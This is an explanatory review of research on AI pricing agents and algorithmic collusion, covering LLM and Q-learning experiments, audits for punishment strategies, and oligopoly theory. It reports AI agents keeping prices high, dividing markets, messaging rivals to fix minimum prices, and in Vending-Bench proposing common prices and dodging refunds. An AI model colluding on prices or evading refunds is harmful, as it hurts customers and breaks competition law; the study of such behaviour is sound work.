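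The wording of the prompts seems to explain the gap by changing what the agents paid attention to, not by teaching them something about demand. When the researchers asked fresh agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, both kinds already knew that it does, answering yes in all 20 trials.

The agents' written plans give some idea of why they charged high prices. Each agent wrote plans for its successor in the next period, and the plans from all 42 runs came to 88,419 sentences. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of those came from agents with the first prompt. In the rest of the text, agents with the first prompt wrote more about keeping prices in a profitable range, and agents with the second wrote more about undercutting and exploring.

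A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound each run to a point between periods 2 and 13, erased the agent's notes, and replaced its plans with one of three sentences about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such tests, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than the price it had originally set. The increase was 0.058 with the second prompt and 0.020 with the first, which suggests that the first prompt already leads agents to avoid price wars, whether or not they write about them.

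Planting a sentence about undercutting lowered the next price by 0.038 even though the notes were erased in the same way, which is evidence against the possibility that erasing the notes itself raised prices. The text of the plans therefore influences the price, but the effect of a single sentence is small compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Because so few plans mention price wars, those mentions probably account for only part of the result.

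The researchers also regressed each agent's price on the previous period's prices, using periods 101 to 300. Under the first prompt, if the rival's last price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price tended to be about 0.010 lower. Under the second, it was about 0.002 lower, and the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, with a coefficient of 0.48 under the first prompt and 0.28 under the second, so a response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. The direction fits, but even under the first prompt the response was only about a tenth of the rival's cut, which is much milder than Harrington's rule, under which one cut ends cooperation for good.

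Another experiment casts doubt on whether careful wording could solve the problem. In theory, impatient firms collude less, so the researchers changed the second prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as before. Perhaps mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents write more about it.

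In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a little over 40% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. This result was still clearly supracompetitive, but lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt.

Other models don't always set prices as high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, keeping the prompts and market unchanged. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of the prompts' wording was much more consistent between the two models than the level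 of prices was.

AI pricing agents can come to charge high prices without any bad faith from the firms that use them. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks the model in advance whether it will collude. They put that question to ChatGPT and received an assurance that it would not.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by dividing markets between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studies two firms that each decide how much of two goods to produce. The more of a good they produce in total, the lower its price. In the main version, firm A makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and firm B's costs are reversed. Each good sells at a price of $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total quantity of that good.

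In the one-shot equilibrium, both firms make both goods, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only the good that is cheaper for it and restricts output like a monopolist, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market this way is as open to cheating as charging a high price. If firm A keeps making 60 units of the first good, firm B can earn an extra 200 that round by making 20 units of it too, but firm A may respond by entering firm B's market.

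The agents were language models told to maximise total profit over an unknown number of rounds. They saw 15 rounds of market history and kept written notes, much as in the pricing experiments, but could not communicate. Lin and colleagues describe no rule against dividing markets and no observer. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its one-shot equilibrium level. Perfect collusion would have reduced it to 67%.

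Some specialisation is efficient here, because each firm is better at making one of the goods, so an outsider who saw only which firm made what might not suspect collusion. But the agents still divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, which leaves almost no efficiency gain. Agents also never went back into a market they had left, although doing so would have brought a short-term profit. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. The agents may also have stopped experimenting, which can't be ruled out because no one forced an agent back in to see what the other would do.

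The researchers tested six models, each paired with a copy of itself. Many divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

### When the agents differ

Competing firms will often buy software from different vendors. This might protect customers, because an agent should be worse at predicting a rival that works differently.

Theory partly supports this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* models two sellers that can differ in patience and in how precisely they monitor the market. In the two-firm market used here, both firms need a discount factor of at least 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price with Harrington's rule. If one firm's is 0.95 and the other's is 0.20, the impatient firm undercuts despite the other's patience. Collusion is also harder to sustain when a firm has poor data on its rival's prices, because it may miss a price cut or mistake a drop in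 demand for one.

Some other differences between agents lower prices less. When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the first prompt and its rival the second, both still charged supracompetitive prices. The agent with the first prompt charged more and earned less than its rival.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* examines such differences much more fully. It puts four sellers in the market, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Collusion is harder to sustain with four sellers than with two, and by the same calculation the minimum discount factor rises from 0.39 to about 0.56. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit over an unknown number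 of rounds. The prompt contained nothing about coordination, rules or an observer, and the agents could not communicate.

Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the eleven combinations. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
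|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The same prompt led to near-monopoly profits with one model and near-competitive profits with GPT. GPT's profit index was low mostly because its prices were so high that customers left the market, although a low index usually suggests competition.

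The high prices result largely from where the agents start and when they stop changing their prices. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude agent opened at 2.50. Both are above the monopoly price, so prices fall at first. Over the first 30 periods, Gemini changed its price about half the time, often cutting it after a rival undercut it. Prices then stayed where the early fall had left them, because Gemini changed its price in only 8% of the later periods and Claude in 3%. When a rival newly undercut them in those later periods, Gemini cut its own price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude 18%.

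AI agents can end up charging high prices with very little strategy. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all four sellers kept their price at 3.00 throughout, earning less than half the competitive profit. According to the demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much in a single period by cutting its price to around 1.78. In their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This looks very much like a mistake, and it suggests that an agent's own account of collusion can be unreliable.

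Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. A market with two Gemini and two Claude agents was more profitable than a market of either model alone. Gemini also raised profits when paired with DeepSeek, whose agents on their own were the most inclined to cut prices. Profits were close to the competitive level in the market with one agent from each model. However, after a correction for testing seven mixtures, only the result for this four-way mixture remains statistically significant, and on only one of the two main tests. As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones.

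*Institutional AI* (2026) reran the market-division experiment with newer models and supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

In a mixed market, the model that keeps the price up gains the least from it, with the exception of GPT. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That difference of 0.06 was enough to give DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. This resembles price leadership, where one firm sets a high price and the others sell more by staying just below it. The firm with the highest profit may therefore never have raised its price.

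### When the agents can send messages

Agents that can talk to each other do not have to rely on slow experiments with prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated trading venue with three buyers and three sellers, all run by language models. The agents traded in auctions of eight rounds, and each agent's stated goal was to maximise its total profit. A matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, so a seller could raise the price by asking for more, as long as the trade still went through.

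The agents had an optional message channel, described to them as similar to WhatsApp. The prompt explained how to send messages but did not suggest what to write. Sellers running on models from every major developer used the channel to propose minimum prices. One agent, running on Mistral Medium 3, wrote, "Let's hold asks above 60 to maintain price discipline." Some groups agreed to take turns winning the best trades. This is explicit collusion, since the agents stated the terms and asked each other to confirm them.

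OpenAI's language model o3 read the records and scored the conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, both made by xAI. These figures are rough at best, because o3 was one of the 13 models tested and no court or lawyer checked its scores. The report also gives no prices from the same auctions without messages, so it is unclear how much the messages raised prices.

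Some of the conduct may not have been collusion between competitors. When the experimenter stopped sellers from messaging each other, they coordinated with buyers instead. In one of these games, an agent running on Claude Opus 4 wrote to a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52." In a sealed auction this could shut out other traders, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in ordinary trade, so the messages between sellers are better evidence of collusion.

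The prompts included no ban on coordinating prices and no notice that anyone would read the messages. They described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with a separate system handling risk checks. A human trader given these instructions might well conclude that someone else was responsible for compliance.

Agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation had a broader task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, buying stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents, one of several dubious tactics it used. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it also avoided paying refunds and earned far more than the other models.

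The model's instructions encouraged high prices. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" and that it worked out it was in a simulation. It therefore had permission to be ruthless and some reason to think that no real customer would suffer. An agent that prices high under those conditions might behave better in a real shop, but a firm that gave it the same instruction would have little reason to expect that.

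Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, rejected a similar plan to raise prices with a rival called George. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that the plan was "risky and probably against the rules". The model suspected there was a rule even though no one had stated one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on ethical grounds, but Opus 4.8 seemed more concerned about the consequences for itself.

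### Whether small simulations exaggerate

Nearly all of this evidence comes from markets with two to six traders, no new entrants and constant costs. In the pricing experiments, every agent also receives an exact record of its rivals' past prices. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out much of the complexity of real ones and that they tested only one run length. Critics can reasonably argue that it is unusually easy to coordinate in such markets.

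Fish and colleagues also relaxed some of these simplifications. Both prompts still led to supracompetitive prices when demand varied at random from period to period, and when one firm's product was better than the other's. They also tried auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Competition should drive both bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit. Agents whose prompt emphasised that lower bids mean lower payments each kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while agents whose prompt emphasised that higher bids win more often kept almost nothing.

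Whether language models keep prices high can depend heavily on how a firm connects them to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first tried seven standard learning algorithms against each other. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high against each other when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. When they saw only a summary of their own profits and chose the probability of charging each price every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

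The second arrangement also costs less to run, so a firm might choose it for reasons unrelated to competition law. Because the two arrangements differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference lowers prices. It does show that a result from one design may not hold for another, even with the same kind of model in the same market.

The choice of model may exaggerate the effect too. Fish and colleagues picked the model that priced best as a monopolist, and the cheaper model Garra substituted colluded less. But firms would probably also choose pricing agents that are good at finding profitable prices, so the same selection could happen in real markets.

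Simulations can also understate the problem. Most block all communication, but the trading and vending experiments suggest that agents will use a message channel if they have one. The simulations also model customers with a fixed formula, although real customers may soon use AI agents of their own. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), in which a platform and its sellers each learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, leaving consumers worse off even though the platform and sellers had no agreement.

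The size of the effect in real markets remains very uncertain. The profit index in these experiments ranges from below zero to above 0.9, depending on the model, the prompt and the number of sellers, and no field study has yet measured what happens when competing firms let language models set their prices. The German petrol stations are the best available check on the simulations, but they used an older generation of software.

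## Telling collusion from habit and error

Two agents that both charge 1.93 leave the same price record whether or not they are colluding. They might be colluding by following Harrington's rule, under which each agent answers any price cut with competitive prices. Or each might simply add 0.93 to its unit cost and ignore its rival, which is not collusion. The two cases would look different only if an agent cut its price. If its rival followed Harrington's rule, a cut to 1.66 would raise the agent's profit for only one period. If its rival used the fixed markup, the same cut would raise the agent's profit from 33.7 to 41.2 in every period, so only inertia keeps the price at 1.93.

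High prices can also come from misreading the market. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put a very small language model in the two-firm market without training it to set prices. It charged about 7.40 on average and earned 13% of the competitive profit, too little for a cartel to choose those prices. A flaw in learning can also keep prices high if it leads an agent to give up on low prices before testing them properly.

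Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine from spurious collusion in a follow-up paper in 2023. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises genuine collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments, and spurious collusion as high prices that persist only because the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut.

### The dispute over Q-learning

The case for genuine collusion rests on an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in the original 2020 study. They let two Q-learning agents finish learning, then cut one agent's price for a single period to whatever would earn it the most in that period. The rival kept following its learned strategy throughout, and the agent whose price was cut returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

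After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its price in the next period, on average over 1,000 runs. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3–4%.

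Other results are also consistent with collusion. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a resting point. Agents without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, earned little more than the competitive profit. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35, which gives future profits little weight, captured only 16% of the extra profit a monopoly would make.

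Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) showed that Q-learning agents can also keep prices high without punishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains their comparison. A standard agent updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so it may stop charging a low price that happened to do badly and never correct its estimate for that price. Asker and colleagues compared this design with one that updates its estimates for all prices in every period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. The standard agents settled above the competitive price, while the others settled at it. Both kinds maximized only current profit, so the threat of later punishment can't explain the difference.

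The second design would be hard for a real firm to use, because the firm would need a good model of demand to know what it would have earned at prices it never charged. The result also doesn't prove that the far-sighted agents in Calvano and colleagues' study made the same mistake. It does mean that high prices alone are weak evidence of punishment between Q-learning agents.

Abada and Lambin (2023) give a related explanation, which *Learning to Charge More* summarises as imperfect exploration. On their account, the agents aren't sophisticated enough to collude and have just experimented too little. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes supporting work in which Q-learning agents that experimented enough showed no collusion.

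*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) limits the market to two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, so that every strategy can be listed. An agent that remembers one period then faces four possible situations and has 16 possible strategies. Two of these are collusive equilibria if both agents use them. One is a one-period version of Harrington's rule. The other is more forgiving and charges 1.93 if the two firms' last prices matched and 1.47 if they differed.

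About 43% of the 1,000 runs ended in one of the collusive equilibria, about 4% in permanent competition, and the other 53% in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues also built a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Agents A and B both start at 1.93. If someone forces A to charge 1.47 for one period, both charge 1.47 in the next period and return to 1.93 in the one after. A gains about 3 and then loses about 11, just as if B had punished it. But A's strategy is to stay at 1.93 when B undercuts it, so B could charge 1.47 forever and earn 36.8 per period. Forcing B to cut would have exposed this pair, but with 15 prices the number of possible pairs has 530 digits, which is too many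 to list.

*Artificial Collusion* also raises a practical objection. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent's earnings after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of their total value, but the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to collude. The published version adds that the firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, which suggests they would need an explicit agreement first.

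Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could train their agents offline before deploying them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested what carries over from such training. They trained 1,024 pairs, stopped the learning, and matched agents with partners from other runs. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, not far above the competitive level. In an earlier, similar swap by Calvano and colleagues, the agents kept learning and recovered part of their profit, but only after tens of thousands more periods.

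The same 1,024 pairs reproduced the forced-cut result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of them, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. This response is odd if the purpose of price cuts is to protect a cartel, but Epivent and Lambin, who had found the same pattern earlier, accept that an equilibrium strategy could include it. In 914 pairs, the learned strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible situations. Observing that agents return to high prices after a cut therefore does little to explain why they do.

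Their most damaging result concerns longer deviations, which may involve more than one price cut. For each agent, they calculated the most profitable long-run plan against its partner's fixed strategy. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than carrying on as before. In five pairs that they trained to Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%.

Q-learning agents react to a price cut, usually in a way that makes a single cut unprofitable, so a fixed habit doesn't describe them well. But the high prices seem to last mainly because the agents have stopped experimenting. A rival that kept searching could usually find a more profitable strategy.

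### Copying a market to test for punishment

Tran and Yu's audit extends the forced cut to language models, which are harder to test because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. The researchers let two agents play, then save the market with each agent's history and notes. In a copy of the market, they lower one agent's price for a single period. They then let both the original and the copy continue.

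The two markets share the same settings for every random choice, so they should stay identical except for the effects of the cut. Suppose both firms were charging 1.81 and the researchers force one to charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1. The researchers also compare the cutting firm's profit in the two markets over the next several periods. When they made copies without a forced cut, models on their own machines gave the same answer 94–98% of the time. Models reached through OpenAI's servers did so only 23–45% of the time, which makes those results noisier but shouldn't bias them.

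A firm may follow a rival's price cut without meaning to punish it. A firm that cares only about current profit would charge about 1.66 against a rival at 1.93 and about 1.55 against a rival at 1.66. It would therefore answer a cut of 0.27 with a cut of about 0.11, a response of roughly 0.4. Tran and Yu call this the best-response baseline, and they count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger. The baseline matters because even a short-sighted version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, followed its rival's earlier prices about twice as closely as GPT-4 had in Fish and colleagues' regression.

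That short-sighted model is one of the audit's placebos, agents with no reason to collude. Some have instructions to maximise only the current period's profit, and others trade alone. If a placebo produces the same result as the real agent, collusion probably isn't the cause.

The placebos were useful in Tran and Yu's other market, where traders know the value of an asset and profit by buying or selling it. Large orders move the price against everyone, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. Far-sighted Q-learning traders cut back 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But short-sighted traders, which had no future punishment to avoid, cut back even further. Random trading by others had made some large orders look bad, so the agents stopped placing them. When a far-sighted trader was forced to deviate, its rivals did not respond, and the deviation was profitable.

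Changing the currency unit helps detect fixed habits. If researchers multiply every cost and price in the market by ten, the competitive price becomes 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25, but the strategic problem is the same. Agents in equilibrium should keep their prices at the same relative position between those two. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost would instead charge 1.50 in the original market, just above the competitive price, and 10.50 in the rescaled one, far below it.

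The researchers also tested whether the audit could detect agents that they knew would punish price cuts. A language model instructed to answer any cut with a period at the competitive price lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, and the cut lost money.

### Who enforces the high price

The table shows the main results from the pricing market. Q-learning agents responded 1.3 for 1 to the most profitable one-period price cut, whereas the responses shown for the language models are to a 10% cut. The last column gives the effect of the most profitable one-period cut in every row. The figures for the trained language models come from the first run of each design.

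| Agents, paired with copies of themselves | Average price | Profit index | Response to a cut | Effect on the firm that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.80 | 0.86 | 1.30 | Loses |
| Language model trained against itself | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Language model trained against tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Gains |
| Language model trained against a cheater | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | Loses |
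| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 2.03 | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that had charged 7.40 before training, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more profit. When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 and to ignore its rival. This brought the price close to the competitive level, but the change of currency unit showed that the model was adding 0.50 out of habit.

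A tit-for-tat rival copies the agent's last price. The model learned to keep its price high against this rival because the rival matched every cut one period later. But a tit-for-tat rival never cuts first, so the model never had to learn how to respond to a cut. When two copies of the trained model met, both charged 2.00, and neither reacted when the researchers forced the other to lower its price. In total, a 10% cut earned the cutting firm extra profit equal to 39% of one period's competitive profit. The result was the same in all three runs.

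The cheating rival was a script that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the periods. The model learned to match the cuts because matching won back customers in the next period. Two copies of this model also charged 2.00 and earned the same profit as the pair trained against tit-for-tat, but each copy matched a 10% cut in full and kept its price down for several periods, so the firm that cut lost money. The model had learned to deal with a cheating rival, and although nobody had trained it to protect a cartel, the same behaviour protected high prices when it met a copy of itself. This could also happen if competing firms used the same model.

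Only four of the nine runs with the cheating rival produced a pair that enforced high prices against a 10% cut, and two of those did so narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be from 14% to 79%. Enforcement was also weak where it existed. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

A price war would have worked better against the cheater. The script stopped cheating for ten periods if the agent answered with a price well below the competitive level, and early in a training session this would have earned the agent more than matching the cheater's price. None of the language models learned to wage a price war unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. Tran and Yu point out that the prompt contains the price needed to match a cut but not the price needed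 for a war. When they replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war during training, the model learned to wage one in all four runs. In three of those runs, copies of the model waged price wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

Tran and Yu also audited nine language models that had instructions but no training in the market. They ran six of these under their own prompt, testing one both with and without reasoning, for seven cases in total. Multiplying prices by ten changed the relative price level in six of the seven, so the models seem to have based their prices partly on the size of the numbers they saw. Qwen3-32B's response to a price cut exceeded the baseline, but so did that of its short-sighted placebo.

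Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. One agent had written in its notes that it should "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, at about 1.81 and 1.87. In another session, prices settled near 2.56, which is higher than even a monopoly would charge. In the remaining five, prices were low, unequal between firms or still falling at the end. Average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

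The best evidence that GPT-5.2's matching was strategic comes from the session at 1.81. The researchers rebuilt it with the same prices, history and notes, including the instruction to match cuts. They changed only the sentence that gave the agent its goal, so that future profit no longer counted. The rival's response fell from a full match to 0.40, about what the baseline predicts. The test covered one session and four forced cuts, so it needs repeating, but the drop is hard to explain if the model was only obeying its notes or copying a number.

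The models' written responses were a poor predictor of their behavior. Some of the open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses.

These results come from two stylised markets, and the trained models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 was the only proprietary model tested in the pricing market, so the results don't establish how other advanced models behave. The audit would also miss an agent that ignores a single price cut but punishes repeated ones.

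A test of a single price cut can also err in the other direction, because that cut may lose money when a longer deviation would be profitable. Tran and Yu classify Q-learning agents as punishers, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say these agents have no punishment mechanism. Both found that the agents also cut their prices when a rival raises its own. They disagree mainly about which deviations a punishment has to deter.

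The audit is cheap to run (the GPT-5.2 tests cost $109), but it needs a market that researchers can copy. In a real market, an analyst would have to build a replica or wait for a firm to cut its price for its own reasons, and that cut may not be a deviation. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) notes that when firms' costs differ, a lower price can partly reflect lower costs.

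### Why the cause matters if buyers pay the same

Customers pay 2.00 whether they buy from the pair trained against tit-for-tat or the pair trained against a cheater. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes the argument that consumers are harmed by the high prices themselves, not by the strategies or learning methods behind them. That is a good reason to use the broader definition of collusion when measuring harm, but it doesn't help in choosing a remedy.

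If a regulator could stop agents from responding to a rival's price cuts, undercutting would become profitable in the market with agents trained against a cheater, and the threat of retaliation would no longer keep the price high. Nothing would change in the market with agents trained against tit-for-tat, because neither agent there responds to cuts. Lowering the price in that market requires a different prompt, a different model or more training. A single competitor willing to try a lower price might also be enough, since no one would punish it.

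Punishment can also be easy to remove. A single sentence about future profit stopped GPT-5.2 from punishing, though a firm would have little reason to make that change if the punishment was earning it money. An authority that recorded only prices could not tell these situations apart, because it would see two firms charging 2.00 every period, with no price cut to test how either would respond.

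## What observation does when collusion is allowed

A competition authority does not change profits in the two-firm market by watching two agents charge 1.93 without fining them. If it keeps its records private, the agents have no financial reason to change their prices unless they expect it to act on those records later. Finding out whether AI agents react to being watched anyway requires experiments.

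A firm can punish a rival's price cut only if it observes the cut. An authority that publishes prices may therefore help firms collude by showing them what their rivals charge. Publishing prices also helps competition by showing buyers where to find the lowest price. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) finds support for both effects in the economic literature.

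### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms want to collude and argued that secret price cutting prevents them. A cartel member earns more by secretly undercutting the agreed price than by keeping to it, until its rivals notice and match the cut. A cartel that detects price cuts slowly or unreliably has to set its price close to the competitive level, so that its members have little to gain from cheating.

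The effect of slow detection is easy to calculate in the two-firm market. Suppose both firms follow Harrington's rule, but each notices a price cut only after $k$ periods. A firm that cuts its price then earns 41.2 in each of those periods before the punishment begins. Collusion holds only if

$$\delta^k \;\ge\; \frac{D-C}{D-N} \approx 0.39.$$

The minimum discount factor for collusion rises to 0.79 if rivals take four periods to notice a deviation and to 0.91 if they take ten. At a discount factor of 0.95, the firms can sustain collusion with a delay of up to about 18 periods.

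In many markets, customers pay less than the posted price because sellers offer private discounts. Stigler reasoned that these discounts work best with a few large buyers. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, a seller that gives it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. Cartels should therefore find it easier to keep prices high for small buyers.

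A rival that never hears about a discount may still notice that it is losing customers, but customers also leave by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20. A fair die would produce 20 or more losses about one time in twelve, so the player can't be sure the die is unfair. Losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, or 400 times, would leave little doubt.

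Stigler worked out how much extra business a seller could win from a rival before the rival's losses looked suspicious. If there are two sellers and customers return to their usual supplier 95% of the time, a secret price cut can safely add about 7% to average sales in a market with 20 buyers, but only 1.5% in a market with 400.

When a government opens sealed bids in public and identifies every bidder's price, sellers can see whether a rival has cut its price. Stigler called this system the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts, and predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who fully and accurately report the prices sellers offer them.

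### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, turned Stigler's problem into a formal model. Firms choose how much to produce and then see only the market price. A low price could mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms restrict their output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. If it falls below the trigger, they compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

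In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so price wars start only because of weak demand. The firms still fight them, because if they ignored low prices that they blamed on demand, each could overproduce without risking a price war, and collusion would end. Green and Porter accept that firms might arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but they find an explicit agreement more natural because there is so much to coordinate.

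False alarms make collusion less valuable. Let $a$ be the chance of a false alarm in a period when everyone is colluding, and $L$ the number of periods that a price war lasts. In the notation of the two-firm market, the value of colluding in their model is

$$V = \frac{N}{1-\delta} + \frac{C-N}{1-\delta + a\,\delta\,(1-\delta^{L})}.$$

The first term is what a firm would earn by competing forever, and the second is its gain from collusion. The gain shrinks as false alarms become more common or price wars get longer.

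The same reasoning applies to the two-firm market if the firms can't see each other's prices and must rely on an imprecise index of average prices. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the only tempting price cut is to 1.66. The table gives the shortest price war that would deter that cut.

| Quality of the index | False alarms per period | Chance of catching a cut | Length of price war | Share of periods at 1.93 | Average price |
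|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 100% | 1 period, never needed | 100% | 1.93 |
| Fairly good | 5% | 50% | 2 periods | 91% | 1.88 |
| Poor | 10% | 25% | 10 periods | 50% | 1.70 |

The firms are equally patient and aim for the same price in all three cases, but customers pay more on average when the firms have a better index. If the poor index revealed a price cut only 15% of the time, no price war, however long, would deter cheating at a target price of 1.93. The firms would have to aim for a lower price or stop colluding.

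Price wars of this kind may have occurred in the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s, before the Sherman Act. Green and Porter compare their model with Porter's separate study of the cartel. His estimates are close to those in an example where each week of collusion has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war, or about one price war a year. Such price wars would have kept the cartel going, but an outsider could easily take them as proof that it kept failing.

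Rotemberg and Saloner offer a rival explanation of how cartels respond to changes in demand. In their model, members are often most tempted to undercut the cartel when demand is high, so the cartel lowers its price then to reduce that temptation. They also cite the railways of the 1880s as support, so the evidence does not clearly favour either theory. Under both theories, even a legal cartel could not simply keep its price at the monopoly level.

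### When an authority publishes prices

Denmark's competition authority accidentally tested the effect of better price information. In the early 1990s, Danish law did not ban agreements between competitors outright. The authority could order firms to end an agreement only after judging it on its merits. The law relied mainly on transparency to promote competition.

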